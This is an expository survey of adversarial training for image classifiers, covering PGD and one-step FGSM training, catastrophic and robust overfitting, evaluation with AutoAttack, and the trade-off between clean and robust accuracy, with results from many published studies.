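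Latorre and colleagues proposed a replacement that uses several adversarial examples of the same input to look for a direction. On CIFAR-10, it was more stable than PGD training and gained robustness faster in the early stages. But PGD training did better on networks that combine on-off units with batch normalisation, a common design. The researchers acknowledge that current theory cannot explain why, so the case for step 4 in real networks rests mostly on experimental results.

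Ties between worst inputs do less harm when the loss is convex in the weights, as the logistic loss is. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses a version of the theorem in which the gradient at any worst input is a subgradient, the slope of a plane that touches the worst-case loss and never rises above it. A small enough step against a subgradient moves the weights closer to the best ones, even if it temporarily raises the loss.

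In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which an attacker and a defender take turns. The attacker picks the best attack on the current linear classifier, then the defender picks the best linear classifier for that attack. They proved that this process may never converge, even though the game has a unique equilibrium with a robust classifier.

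### Choosing the settings

The limit ε describes the attacker, so a defender should not tune it for the best score. It should be as large as the changes the defender wants to resist, and small enough that the right label stays the same. Researchers mostly use conventional values, such as 0.3 of the brightness range for MNIST digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so that results are comparable. Training at a slightly larger ε than the test ε can help a little. In *Uncovering the Limits*, raising the training value from 8/255 to 9.6/255 increased robust accuracy at 8/255 from 50.8% to 51.8%.

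The step size and the number of steps together determine how far a pixel can move. From a random start, a pixel may have to cross almost the full width of its range, 2ε, to reach the more damaging side. The original CIFAR-10 attack took seven steps of 2 brightness levels, 14 in all, across a range 16 levels wide. Many shorter steps follow the changing slopes more closely but take more computation. Durgule used 20 steps of ε/4, enough to cross the range two and a half times.

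*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* also reports a direct test of K. The experiment trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of attack steps, using longer steps when there were fewer of them, and then measured robust accuracy with a much stronger group of attacks:

| Attack steps in training (K) | Passes per update (K + 1) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
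|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 70.3% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 87.8% | 47.8% |
| 4 | 5 | 88.0% | 47.9% |
| 8 | 9 | 86.3% | 50.1% |
| 10 | 11 | 84.9% | 50.8% |
| 16 | 17 | 85.9% | 51.3% |

The early steps provide most of the benefit. Going from 10 steps to 16 adds half a point but requires about 55% more computation, which isn't worthwhile for most purposes. Training with fewer than seven steps is risky because it often causes gradient masking unless the designer takes special care. Ten steps at ε = 8/255 remains a common choice, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses it for the standard methods it compares against.

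Restarts are worth the extra computation in testing but not in training. Mądry and colleagues trained without them because each image gets a new random start on every pass through the data, so 200 passes give it 200 starts. During testing the network is fixed, and repeated runs can only find more of its mistakes. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), Pang, Yang and colleagues accordingly trained without restarts and tested with five.

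The attack can maximise a different loss from the one that training minimises, such as the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct one, which finds mistakes faster. Training on CIFAR-10 with this attack produced a network with 54.7% accuracy under 40-step PGD, slightly better than training with the usual loss. Under the stronger group of attacks, its accuracy fell to 48.8%, two percentage points below the network trained with the usual loss, a sign that its gradients were partly masked.

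Stopping the attack on each picture soon after it succeeds has a similar pitfall. It saves time, and when Pang and colleagues tried it, clean accuracy rose by three or four points while accuracy under 10-step PGD barely fell. But accuracy under AutoAttack fell by about two points.

Settings unrelated to the attack can matter just as much. Pang and colleagues reviewed the code and papers of more than twenty adversarial training methods and found that they differed in basic settings. The most important was weight decay, a routine penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. On one wide network, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.4% to 52.2% and barely changed clean accuracy. That is a larger gain than going from 2 attack steps to 16 in the table above. Mądry and colleagues had used 0.0002, and many later methods copied them, so some reported improvements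 over the original method may come more from weight decay than from the new idea.

Robustness also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Networks trained with Adam, a popular optimiser, scored more than four points lower under AutoAttack than those trained with plain gradient steps and momentum. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal signals using running averages. If these averages keep updating during the attack, they include half-finished adversarial examples that the network will never have to classify. Freezing the averages during the attack raised clean accuracy by one or two points at about the same robustness.

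### What each update costs

Each attack step needs a full pass through the network, forward to compute the loss and backward to compute the slopes. The weight update needs one more. An update with K = 7 therefore takes about eight passes, compared with one in ordinary training. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) measured 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes, nearly four days, for the seven-step version. The ratio is 6.9, a little below the theoretical eight.

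On ImageNet, a much larger collection of bigger photographs, the method needed more computing power than most laboratories had at the time. One group used 128 high-end graphics processors. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) still describes the computation needed for multi-step attacks as a severe limit when working with large datasets and deep networks.

Shafahi and colleagues reduced the computation by updating the weights and the pixels at the same time, since the backward pass that computes slopes for the weights can also compute them for the pixels with almost no extra computation. Their method repeats each batch several times in a row so the attack can build up, and makes proportionally fewer passes over the data. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes and the model kept 46.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD with ten restarts, compared with 45.5% for the seven-step model.

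Much of the original four days of training time had little to do with the attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, kept all seven PGD steps but borrowed techniques from fast-training competitions, chiefly a learning-rate schedule that needs fewer passes through the data and lower-precision arithmetic. Training took 69 minutes, compared with the 4,966 they list for the original, and the network kept 50.7% accuracy under a stronger PGD attack than Mądry and colleagues had used. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 82.5% instead of 87.3%, and it used a different network design.

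With the same speed-ups, training with a single FGSM step from a random start took 12 minutes and gave 46.1%. That result depends heavily on the step size, which was 10/255. At 16/255, the same method produced a network with no robustness to PGD.

Attacking only part of each batch also reduces computation. If the program attacks a quarter of the pictures with seven steps, an update takes about 2.75 passes instead of eight. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) questions the assumption behind full attacks that every picture contributes equally to robustness. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) is a more recent attempt to pick the pictures worth attacking.

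### The 2017 results

Mądry and colleagues trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, then released both with a public challenge to break them. The MNIST network was small, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and a layer of 1,024 units. It trained against 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3. The CIFAR-10 network was a residual network, a standard deep design, with layers ten times the usual width. It trained against seven steps of 2 brightness levels at ε = 8. Their accuracy on test images was:

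| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Hardest white-box attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Hardest transfer attack from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The hardest attack on MNIST was PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts, and on CIFAR-10 it was PGD with 20 steps. Without adversarial training, the MNIST network scored 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM, and the CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% on clean pictures and 3.5% under 20-step PGD. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has held up well, scoring 45.3% when Shafahi and colleagues attacked the released model with 100 steps.

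The gap between the two datasets arises because the MNIST network could learn a simple defence that doesn't suit colour photographs. Mądry and colleagues found that the network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of the three did little more than set every pixel below some brightness to zero. This erases small changes to dark pixels and loses little useful information, since digits are mostly pure black or pure white. When the researchers built these features into a network by hand but skipped the adversarial training, PGD still fooled it on every MNIST test image.

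In the transfer attacks, the black-box attacker's success depended heavily on the choice of substitute model. Against the robust CIFAR-10 network, PGD examples made on an undefended network of the same design were almost useless, leaving accuracy at 86.0%. Examples made on another adversarially trained copy lowered it to 64.2%, so an attacker facing a hardened model does better to harden the substitute too. Examples passed between two separately trained undefended copies reduced accuracy to zero, so adversarial training had removed most, but not all, of the vulnerability to transfer attacks.

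Network size mattered more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. The small versions could learn to classify digits when trained on clean images, but when trained against PGD they gave the same answer for every image. No attack can change a constant answer, so giving one keeps the worst-case loss down when a network is too small to do better. Larger versions avoided this and reached steadily lower worst-case losses.

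According to Mądry and colleagues, an ordinary classifier only has to separate points, while a robust one has to separate whole balls around those points. A straight line might separate the points but still cut through several balls, so the robust boundary has to bend around them. On CIFAR-10, widening the network tenfold raised clean accuracy from 92.7% to 95.2% under ordinary training. Under adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%.

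## How the training fails and how to detect it

Adversarial training can look successful while it is failing, because designers usually test the model with the same attack used in training. One-step attacks are the riskiest, since the model may learn to recognise the attack, either early or abruptly midway through a run. PGD training fails more slowly, as the model keeps improving on its training images while getting worse on new ones.

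### Learning to recognise the attack

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained a large ImageNet classifier on FGSM examples. It correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered test images but 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered by up to 8 brightness levels. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network was later also suspiciously more accurate on FGSM-altered images than on unaltered ones.

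Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, then changes the image in one simple, predictable step, so the network can learn to infer the label from the change. They instead trained and tested with a single step towards the label the network predicted as least likely. This attack doesn't use the true label, and accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones.

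Leaking can also go unnoticed. Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label, but misclassifies the same image when the attack doesn't use it. By this count, an FGSM-trained digit classifier from 2014 had leaked 79 of 10,000 labels. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more than 79 errors.

Hiding the true label from the attack does not make one-step training robust. The network trained on single steps toward the least likely label kept only 3.0% accuracy against an attack that took many small steps, compared with 1.8% for an undefended network. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even in training that never used true labels to generate the attacks. It suggests that, for some sizes of change, the one-step direction had come to lower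 the loss, which made the pictures easier to classify.

Many-step attacks don't cause label leaking, probably because their changes are more varied and harder to predict. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on these attacks, but it didn't make their ImageNet models more robust, and they suspected that they needed much larger networks. The following year, Mądry and colleagues got this kind of training to work on smaller images.

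### One-step training that suddenly collapses

Wong and colleagues' fast training method, which uses a single FGSM step from a random start, can produce real robustness. Using an exact solver, they proved that for 96.8% of test digits, no attack with ε = 0.1 could fool a small network trained this way, compared with 96.7% for the same network trained with PGD.

The method is fragile, though. Wong and colleagues found that a small change in the settings could make accuracy under PGD fall abruptly to zero, even on the training pictures. They named this catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a collapse on CIFAR-10 during plain FGSM training at ε = 8/255. It happened at around the 23rd pass through the data:

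| Measured on test images | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Anyone watching only the FGSM accuracy would have seen a sudden, large improvement.

The failure shows up in gradient alignment, which compares the direction of the loss gradient at a picture with its direction at a random nearby point in the ball, averaged over many pictures. It is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the gradient is the same throughout the ball, FGSM finds the exact worst change. Before the collapse this was nearly true, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Afterwards, the gradient at a picture gave almost no information about the rest of the ball, so the network had lowered its training loss by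 making the attack fail.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse even in a network with a single layer of four filters, where they could see the cause. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which amplifies faint noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the others. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to individual filters.

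#### Why a random start helps, and when it stops helping

The random start does not help by adding variety, although Wong and colleagues thought it did. Plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε, so it only produces corners of the ball, while a random start also produces points inside. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether this variety matters by running PGD and then pushing every pixel to the nearer end of its range, so that training used only corners. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training.

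They argued that the random start helps by making the change smaller. For a step of size α from a random start, followed by projection, the average squared change per pixel is

ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

With ε = 8 and α = 10 brightness levels, the mean squared change per pixel is 50.5, so a typical pixel moves by about 7.1 levels instead of 8. The straight-line approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over the shorter distance. With α = 16, the formula gives 64, or exactly 8 levels per pixel, because a step that long takes every pixel to the edge of its range from any starting point. Wong and colleagues' training had collapsed at this step size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also ran FGSM with a step of 7 levels and no randomness. When they stopped both methods early, it reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start.

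A random start therefore only postpones the collapse. In their experiments it raised the largest usable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy fell to zero at 10/255. Longer training also leads to collapse, as a larger ε does. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that random starts delayed the collapse from the 20th pass to the 70th. The fastest run by Wong and colleagues lasted only 15 passes.

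#### Remedies

The simplest precaution is to run PGD on a small batch every so often and stop training when accuracy drops. In one of Wong and colleagues' failed runs, this raised the final robust accuracy from zero to 38.9%. But the network had not finished learning by then, and its clean accuracy was 71.1% instead of 85.2%. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a way to continue the run by switching to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse appears. With this method, even plain FGSM training recovered several times.

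Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried to prevent the collapse with a method they called GradAlign, which adds a penalty for misaligned gradients to the loss:

λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Here η is a random change inside the ball, cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the gradients point the same way. GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 passes. Lowering the penalty requires computing the gradient of a gradient, so training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone.

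de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found a cheaper remedy, N-FGSM. It adds random noise of up to 2ε to every pixel, takes one FGSM step of size ε from there, and skips the projection, so a pixel can end up 3ε away from its original value. They argued that the projection had been undoing part of the FGSM step whenever the noise had already carried a pixel close to its limit. N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign's robust accuracy at about a third of the cost.

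This result is hard to reconcile with the view that smaller changes prevent the collapse, since N-FGSM makes larger changes than FGSM. Strong noise seems to keep the loss smooth within the ball, but de Jorge and colleagues left a full explanation to future work. The step size still has to be chosen carefully. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% robust accuracy, while a step of 1.5ε gave zero.

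The two groups' ImageNet results also conflict. At ε = 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random-start training collapsed after three passes but plain FGSM did not. de Jorge and colleagues found the opposite, with robust accuracy of 0.08% for plain FGSM and about 16.5% with a random start. The collapse evidently depends on training details that neither group has identified, so any one-step run needs regular PGD checks.

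Two-step PGD also collapses at larger ε, as does the "free" method, which updates pixels and weights together. Ten-step PGD still produces more robust models than N-FGSM and GradAlign, by a margin that grows with ε, but according to de Jorge and colleagues its attack takes ten times as much computation as that of N-FGSM. Research on one-step training continues, and in 2026 Teymourian and colleagues proposed a fast method that uses second-order information, meaning how the gradient changes from point to point.

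### Robust overfitting

Training with many-step PGD fails more slowly, through overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) repeated the 2017 CIFAR-10 experiment and tested the network throughout training. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the schedule cut the learning rate at 100 passes through the training data. It then declined to 48.6% by the end of the run, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving slightly however long the run, so most researchers train for as long as they can.

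Rice and colleagues called the decline robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The final ImageNet figure fluctuated widely from one pass to the next, but the loss is clearly large.

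The cause is less clear. The decline begins soon after the learning rate drops, so Rice and colleagues tried lowering the rate more gradually. The curves became smoother, but robust accuracy still declined and its peak was lower. Wider networks did better overall but also lost robustness if training went on too long.

The most reliable remedy was to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the version of the network that scored best. On a smaller network this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, almost the same as the 53.3% from choosing the version with the test set itself. Standard remedies for overfitting did less well when training ran to the end. Blanking out a square of each training image gave 51.2%, blending pairs of images gave 50.9%, and the best setting of weight decay gave 44.8%.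 Only early stopping combined with a large collection of extra images did much better than early stopping alone, at 59.8%.

Much of the apparent advance of TRADES, a 2019 method that balances clean and robust accuracy, came from early stopping. TRADES had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement over PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that this figure came from a version of the network saved before training ended. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point on the test set, reached 57.7% with the same network design and attack.

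Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting are separate problems, despite their similar names. Running PGD on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting, because accuracy on those images keeps rising in the robust case. GradAlign and N-FGSM prevent the sudden collapse of catastrophic overfitting, but networks trained with them for a long time still show the slow decline of robust overfitting. Measuring PGD accuracy on held-out images reveals both.

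### Checking a finished model

The easiest way to strengthen a PGD test is to add steps and random restarts. On Mądry and colleagues' digit network, increasing the steps from 40 to 100 lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, and running the 40-step attack with 20 restarts lowered it by 2.8. Doing both lowered it by 3.9 points, to 89.3%. A tester should keep adding steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling.

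PGD may get stuck even after many steps. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran it for 1,000 steps on several robust networks, using some momentum and seven step sizes. With every step size, the loss tended to level off below what a better search could reach.

A tester can also raise ε in stages until any classifier must fail. Once ε reaches 0.5 of the brightness range, the attacker can make every picture the same grey, so accuracy on ten equally common labels cannot exceed 10%. Mądry and colleagues noticed that an earlier paper that tested only with FGSM had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which is possible only if the attack failed. If accuracy levels off well above chance as ε rises, the attack isn't working properly, and its results at smaller ε are unreliable too.

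#### Why one kind of attack is not enough

More attack steps don't help if the loss has no usable gradient. The gradient of the usual loss shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the true label, and when the probability it assigns to that label is close enough to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero. This can happen without the network becoming any more robust. For example, multiplying all its output scores by 1,000 makes it extremely confident but never changes which label comes first. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence with this problem. Its accuracy was 79.7% under their improved version of PGD with the usual loss, but only 40.2% under a combination of attacks.

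Another loss does not depend on the scale of the classifier's scores. It divides the true label's lead over its closest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the true label scores 10 and the other two labels score 8 and 2, the ratio is 2/8, or 0.25. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 gives 2,000/8,000, which is still 0.25. The attack tries to push this ratio below zero, where the classifier gets the answer wrong.

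AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that testers can't weaken it through poor tuning:

1. A version of PGD on the usual loss that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress slows, then continues from the best point so far.
2. The same search with the scale-free loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong labels.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake instead of the highest loss within the ball. It also aims at nine wrong labels.
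4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients and may query the model 5,000 times per image.

An image counts as safe only if all four attacks fail. Using different attacks matters because each does badly on some models. One defence had 79.3% accuracy both on clean images and under FAB, but 20.4% under Square Attack.

#### What AutoAttack found

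Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that did not use randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight.

AutoAttack reduced the 2017 CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 44.0%, 1.8 points below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had measured with 20-step PGD. Croce and Hein list a three-point drop because they give the reported figure as 47.0%, but the drop is small either way. Several defences with higher reported robustness turned out to be much less robust than this network.

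Wong and colleagues' one-step network fell from 46.1% to 43.2%, less than a point behind the 2017 network. The "free" method fell further, by nearly five points to 41.5%. Rice and colleagues' network, trained with early-stopped PGD, still scored about the same as TRADES (53.4% against 53.1%), though the training settings differed.

Testing with PGD alone can still overstate a model's robustness. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a small module to a PGD-trained network that rescales its internal signals. Accuracy rose 9.5 points under 20-step PGD (from 49.1% to 58.7%) but only 3.0 points under AutoAttack (from 44.3% to 47.3%). Two older modules in the same comparison did better than the unmodified network under PGD but slightly worse under AutoAttack.

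Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it still makes sense to treat it as one, because its attacks are fixed in advance and can't exploit the particular design of a new defence as an adaptive attack would. For defences that use randomness, Croce and Hein had to modify AutoAttack. They averaged each gradient over 20 random draws and left out FAB, an attack that stops so close to the decision boundary that a slight random variation can undo its changes. The modified test reduced one randomised defence's accuracy under attack from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

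## What robustness costs in accuracy, data and model size

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images, even when the training goes well. It lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by about eight percentage points. Researchers have since raised both clean and robust accuracy, largely by training on many more images, but robust networks are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. Researchers disagree about how much of this gap is unavoidable.

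### Why accuracy and robustness can conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. In their example, the strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean is slightly above zero (+η) when the label is +1 and slightly below zero (−η) when the label is −1.

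With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each has the right sign only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise a hundredfold, to 0.01, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on the weak features, because together they predict the label better than the strong feature does.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 hardly moves the strong feature but can shift the centre of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, where it would be if the label were the opposite. The classifier that averages the weak features is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

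A more sophisticated classifier cannot do much better. If the attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose strong feature is right, the result looks just like an unaltered input from the other class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. The classifier can't tell the two apart, so it can't get both right. Unaltered inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy gets at most a fifth of them wrong, so it gets at most about a fifth of the attacked inputs right. The exact limit on its robust accuracy is 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%. If the strong feature is right with probability p, the general rule is

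robust accuracy ≤ p / (1 − p) × clean error

More training data would not raise this limit, because it comes from the task itself.

Real images may work similarly. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one ignored them. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. As they added more weakly correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

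People recognise objects accurately without being fooled by tiny changes, which suggests that a model could be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore. They also found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but the benefit disappeared as the training set grew.

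### Balancing the two kinds of error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change can push across its decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a natural error of 12.7%. A 20-step PGD attack raised total error to 54.2%, so boundary error was at least 41.5%.

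Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part. Writing f(x) for the classifier's output on a picture x, and x′ for an altered version inside the ball, the loss is

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term of the TRADES loss is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. The second measures how far an attack can move the output from its value on the clean picture, and reducing it pushes the decision boundary away from the data. Standard adversarial training instead compares the output on the attacked picture with the true label. Because the second term doesn't use the label, it can also be computed on unlabelled pictures. The attack is still PGD, but it has to start from a slightly altered picture, since the two outputs are identical at the original and the gradient there is zero.

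The weight 1/λ controls how much clean accuracy the training gives up for robustness. Zhang and colleagues varied it on a CIFAR-10 network and measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 5. On MNIST, with ε at 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

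Zhang and colleagues also give an extreme example of the conflict, a line divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every point positive is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, so its robust error is lower. The attacker can move an input to a place where the correct label is different, so ε is too large for the data.

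### How far robust classifiers trail ordinary ones

Papers on adversarial training usually report clean and robust accuracy without saying how accurate an ordinary network would be. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated the difference for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack. The average gaps in clean accuracy, in percentage points, were:

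| Dataset and attack limit | Models | Behind the best ordinary model | Behind the median ordinary model | Behind a matched design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

The ℓ2 limit applies to the whole change instead of to each pixel. The square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes can be no more than 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

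The choice of baseline can double the apparent loss of accuracy, as it does on ImageNet. The best ordinary models there use different designs and often far more computation, so comparing against them also measures the effect of those differences. An ordinary model of the same design is a fairer baseline, but for 94 of the 184 models Bunzel matched, nobody had published an ordinary result for the exact design, so he used a related one. The most robust model in the ℓ2 group appears slightly more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, but that counterpart is a much smaller network. Among exact matches only, the average accuracy gaps range from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

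Even when two models share the same architecture, the measured loss of accuracy depends on which ordinarily trained model is the baseline. For WideResNet-28-10, a common design, Bunzel gives an ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy of 96.0%, while RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained copy at 94.8%. One adversarially trained version has 92.4% clean accuracy and 67.3% robust accuracy, so its clean accuracy is either 3.6 or 2.4 points lower. It also trained on 20 million synthetic images, which the ordinary versions presumably did not use, so adversarial training alone may reduce clean accuracy by more.

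*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) trained three sizes of a modern image network on ImageNet, once with ordinary training and once with adversarial training. Ordinary training gave clean accuracies between 80.4% and 82.7%, and adversarial training lowered them by about 10 points.

Bunzel's averages also include many old models, and one certified network with 44.7% clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ group average 93.7% clean accuracy, which is 5.9 points behind the best ordinary model instead of 12.0. But Gonçalves and colleagues still report a modest loss of clean accuracy from their 2026 module, and call this a common trade-off in adversarial training.

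#### The current records

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, but the second figure is too high. The model is a modified version of a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The modification suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals, which can also weaken a gradient attack. Robust accuracy fell to 73.10% under an attack that replaced this step with a smooth approximation, a method Athalye and colleagues had used against earlier defences. RobustBench now ranks the model second, behind the unmodified network, which has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

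The same modification had apparently set a record on CIFAR-100, but its robust accuracy fell in the same way, from 44.78% to 42.25%. The leader on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list has 42.66% robust and 75.2% clean accuracy. Another entry combines a robust network with an ordinary one and reaches 41.8% robust and 83.1% clean accuracy. Running two networks thus gains almost 8 points of clean accuracy over the leader and loses less than one point of robust accuracy.

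Neither CIFAR list has an entry from after 2024. On ImageNet, Bunzel names a model with 62.1% robust accuracy as the best, but may have missed a stronger one. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reported in 2024 that its largest network, trained on a web-scale image collection, beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points.

### What more data and larger models can buy

Better training data can raise clean and robust accuracy together. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with one million synthetic images in 2021 reached 87.3% clean and 60.7% robust accuracy. In 2023, the same architecture trained with 20 million images from a better generator reached 92.4% clean and 67.3% robust accuracy.

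Bartoldson and colleagues measured such gains systematically. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, using the TRADES loss and 10-step PGD. They then fitted a formula for the loss on test images:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones, measured by a score called FID, which is zero for a perfect match.

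The formula predicts how best to divide additional computation between a larger network and more data. With good synthetic images and a hundred times as much computation, the network and the dataset should each grow about tenfold. With the worst images tested, a simpler version of the analysis favoured a network about 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as many images, because additional poor images help less.

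Bartoldson and colleagues used these predictions to train better models. The previous leading network had 267 million weights and 70.7% robust accuracy. With the same training computation, they reached 71.6% by training a network with 79 million weights on more data. Their 73.71% record came from a larger run that used 300 million synthetic images.

They were much less optimistic about further scaling, predicting in 2024 that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic data. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. Their record run used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extends the fitted curve across almost nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes the training methods and network designs of the time, so a more efficient method could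 change it.

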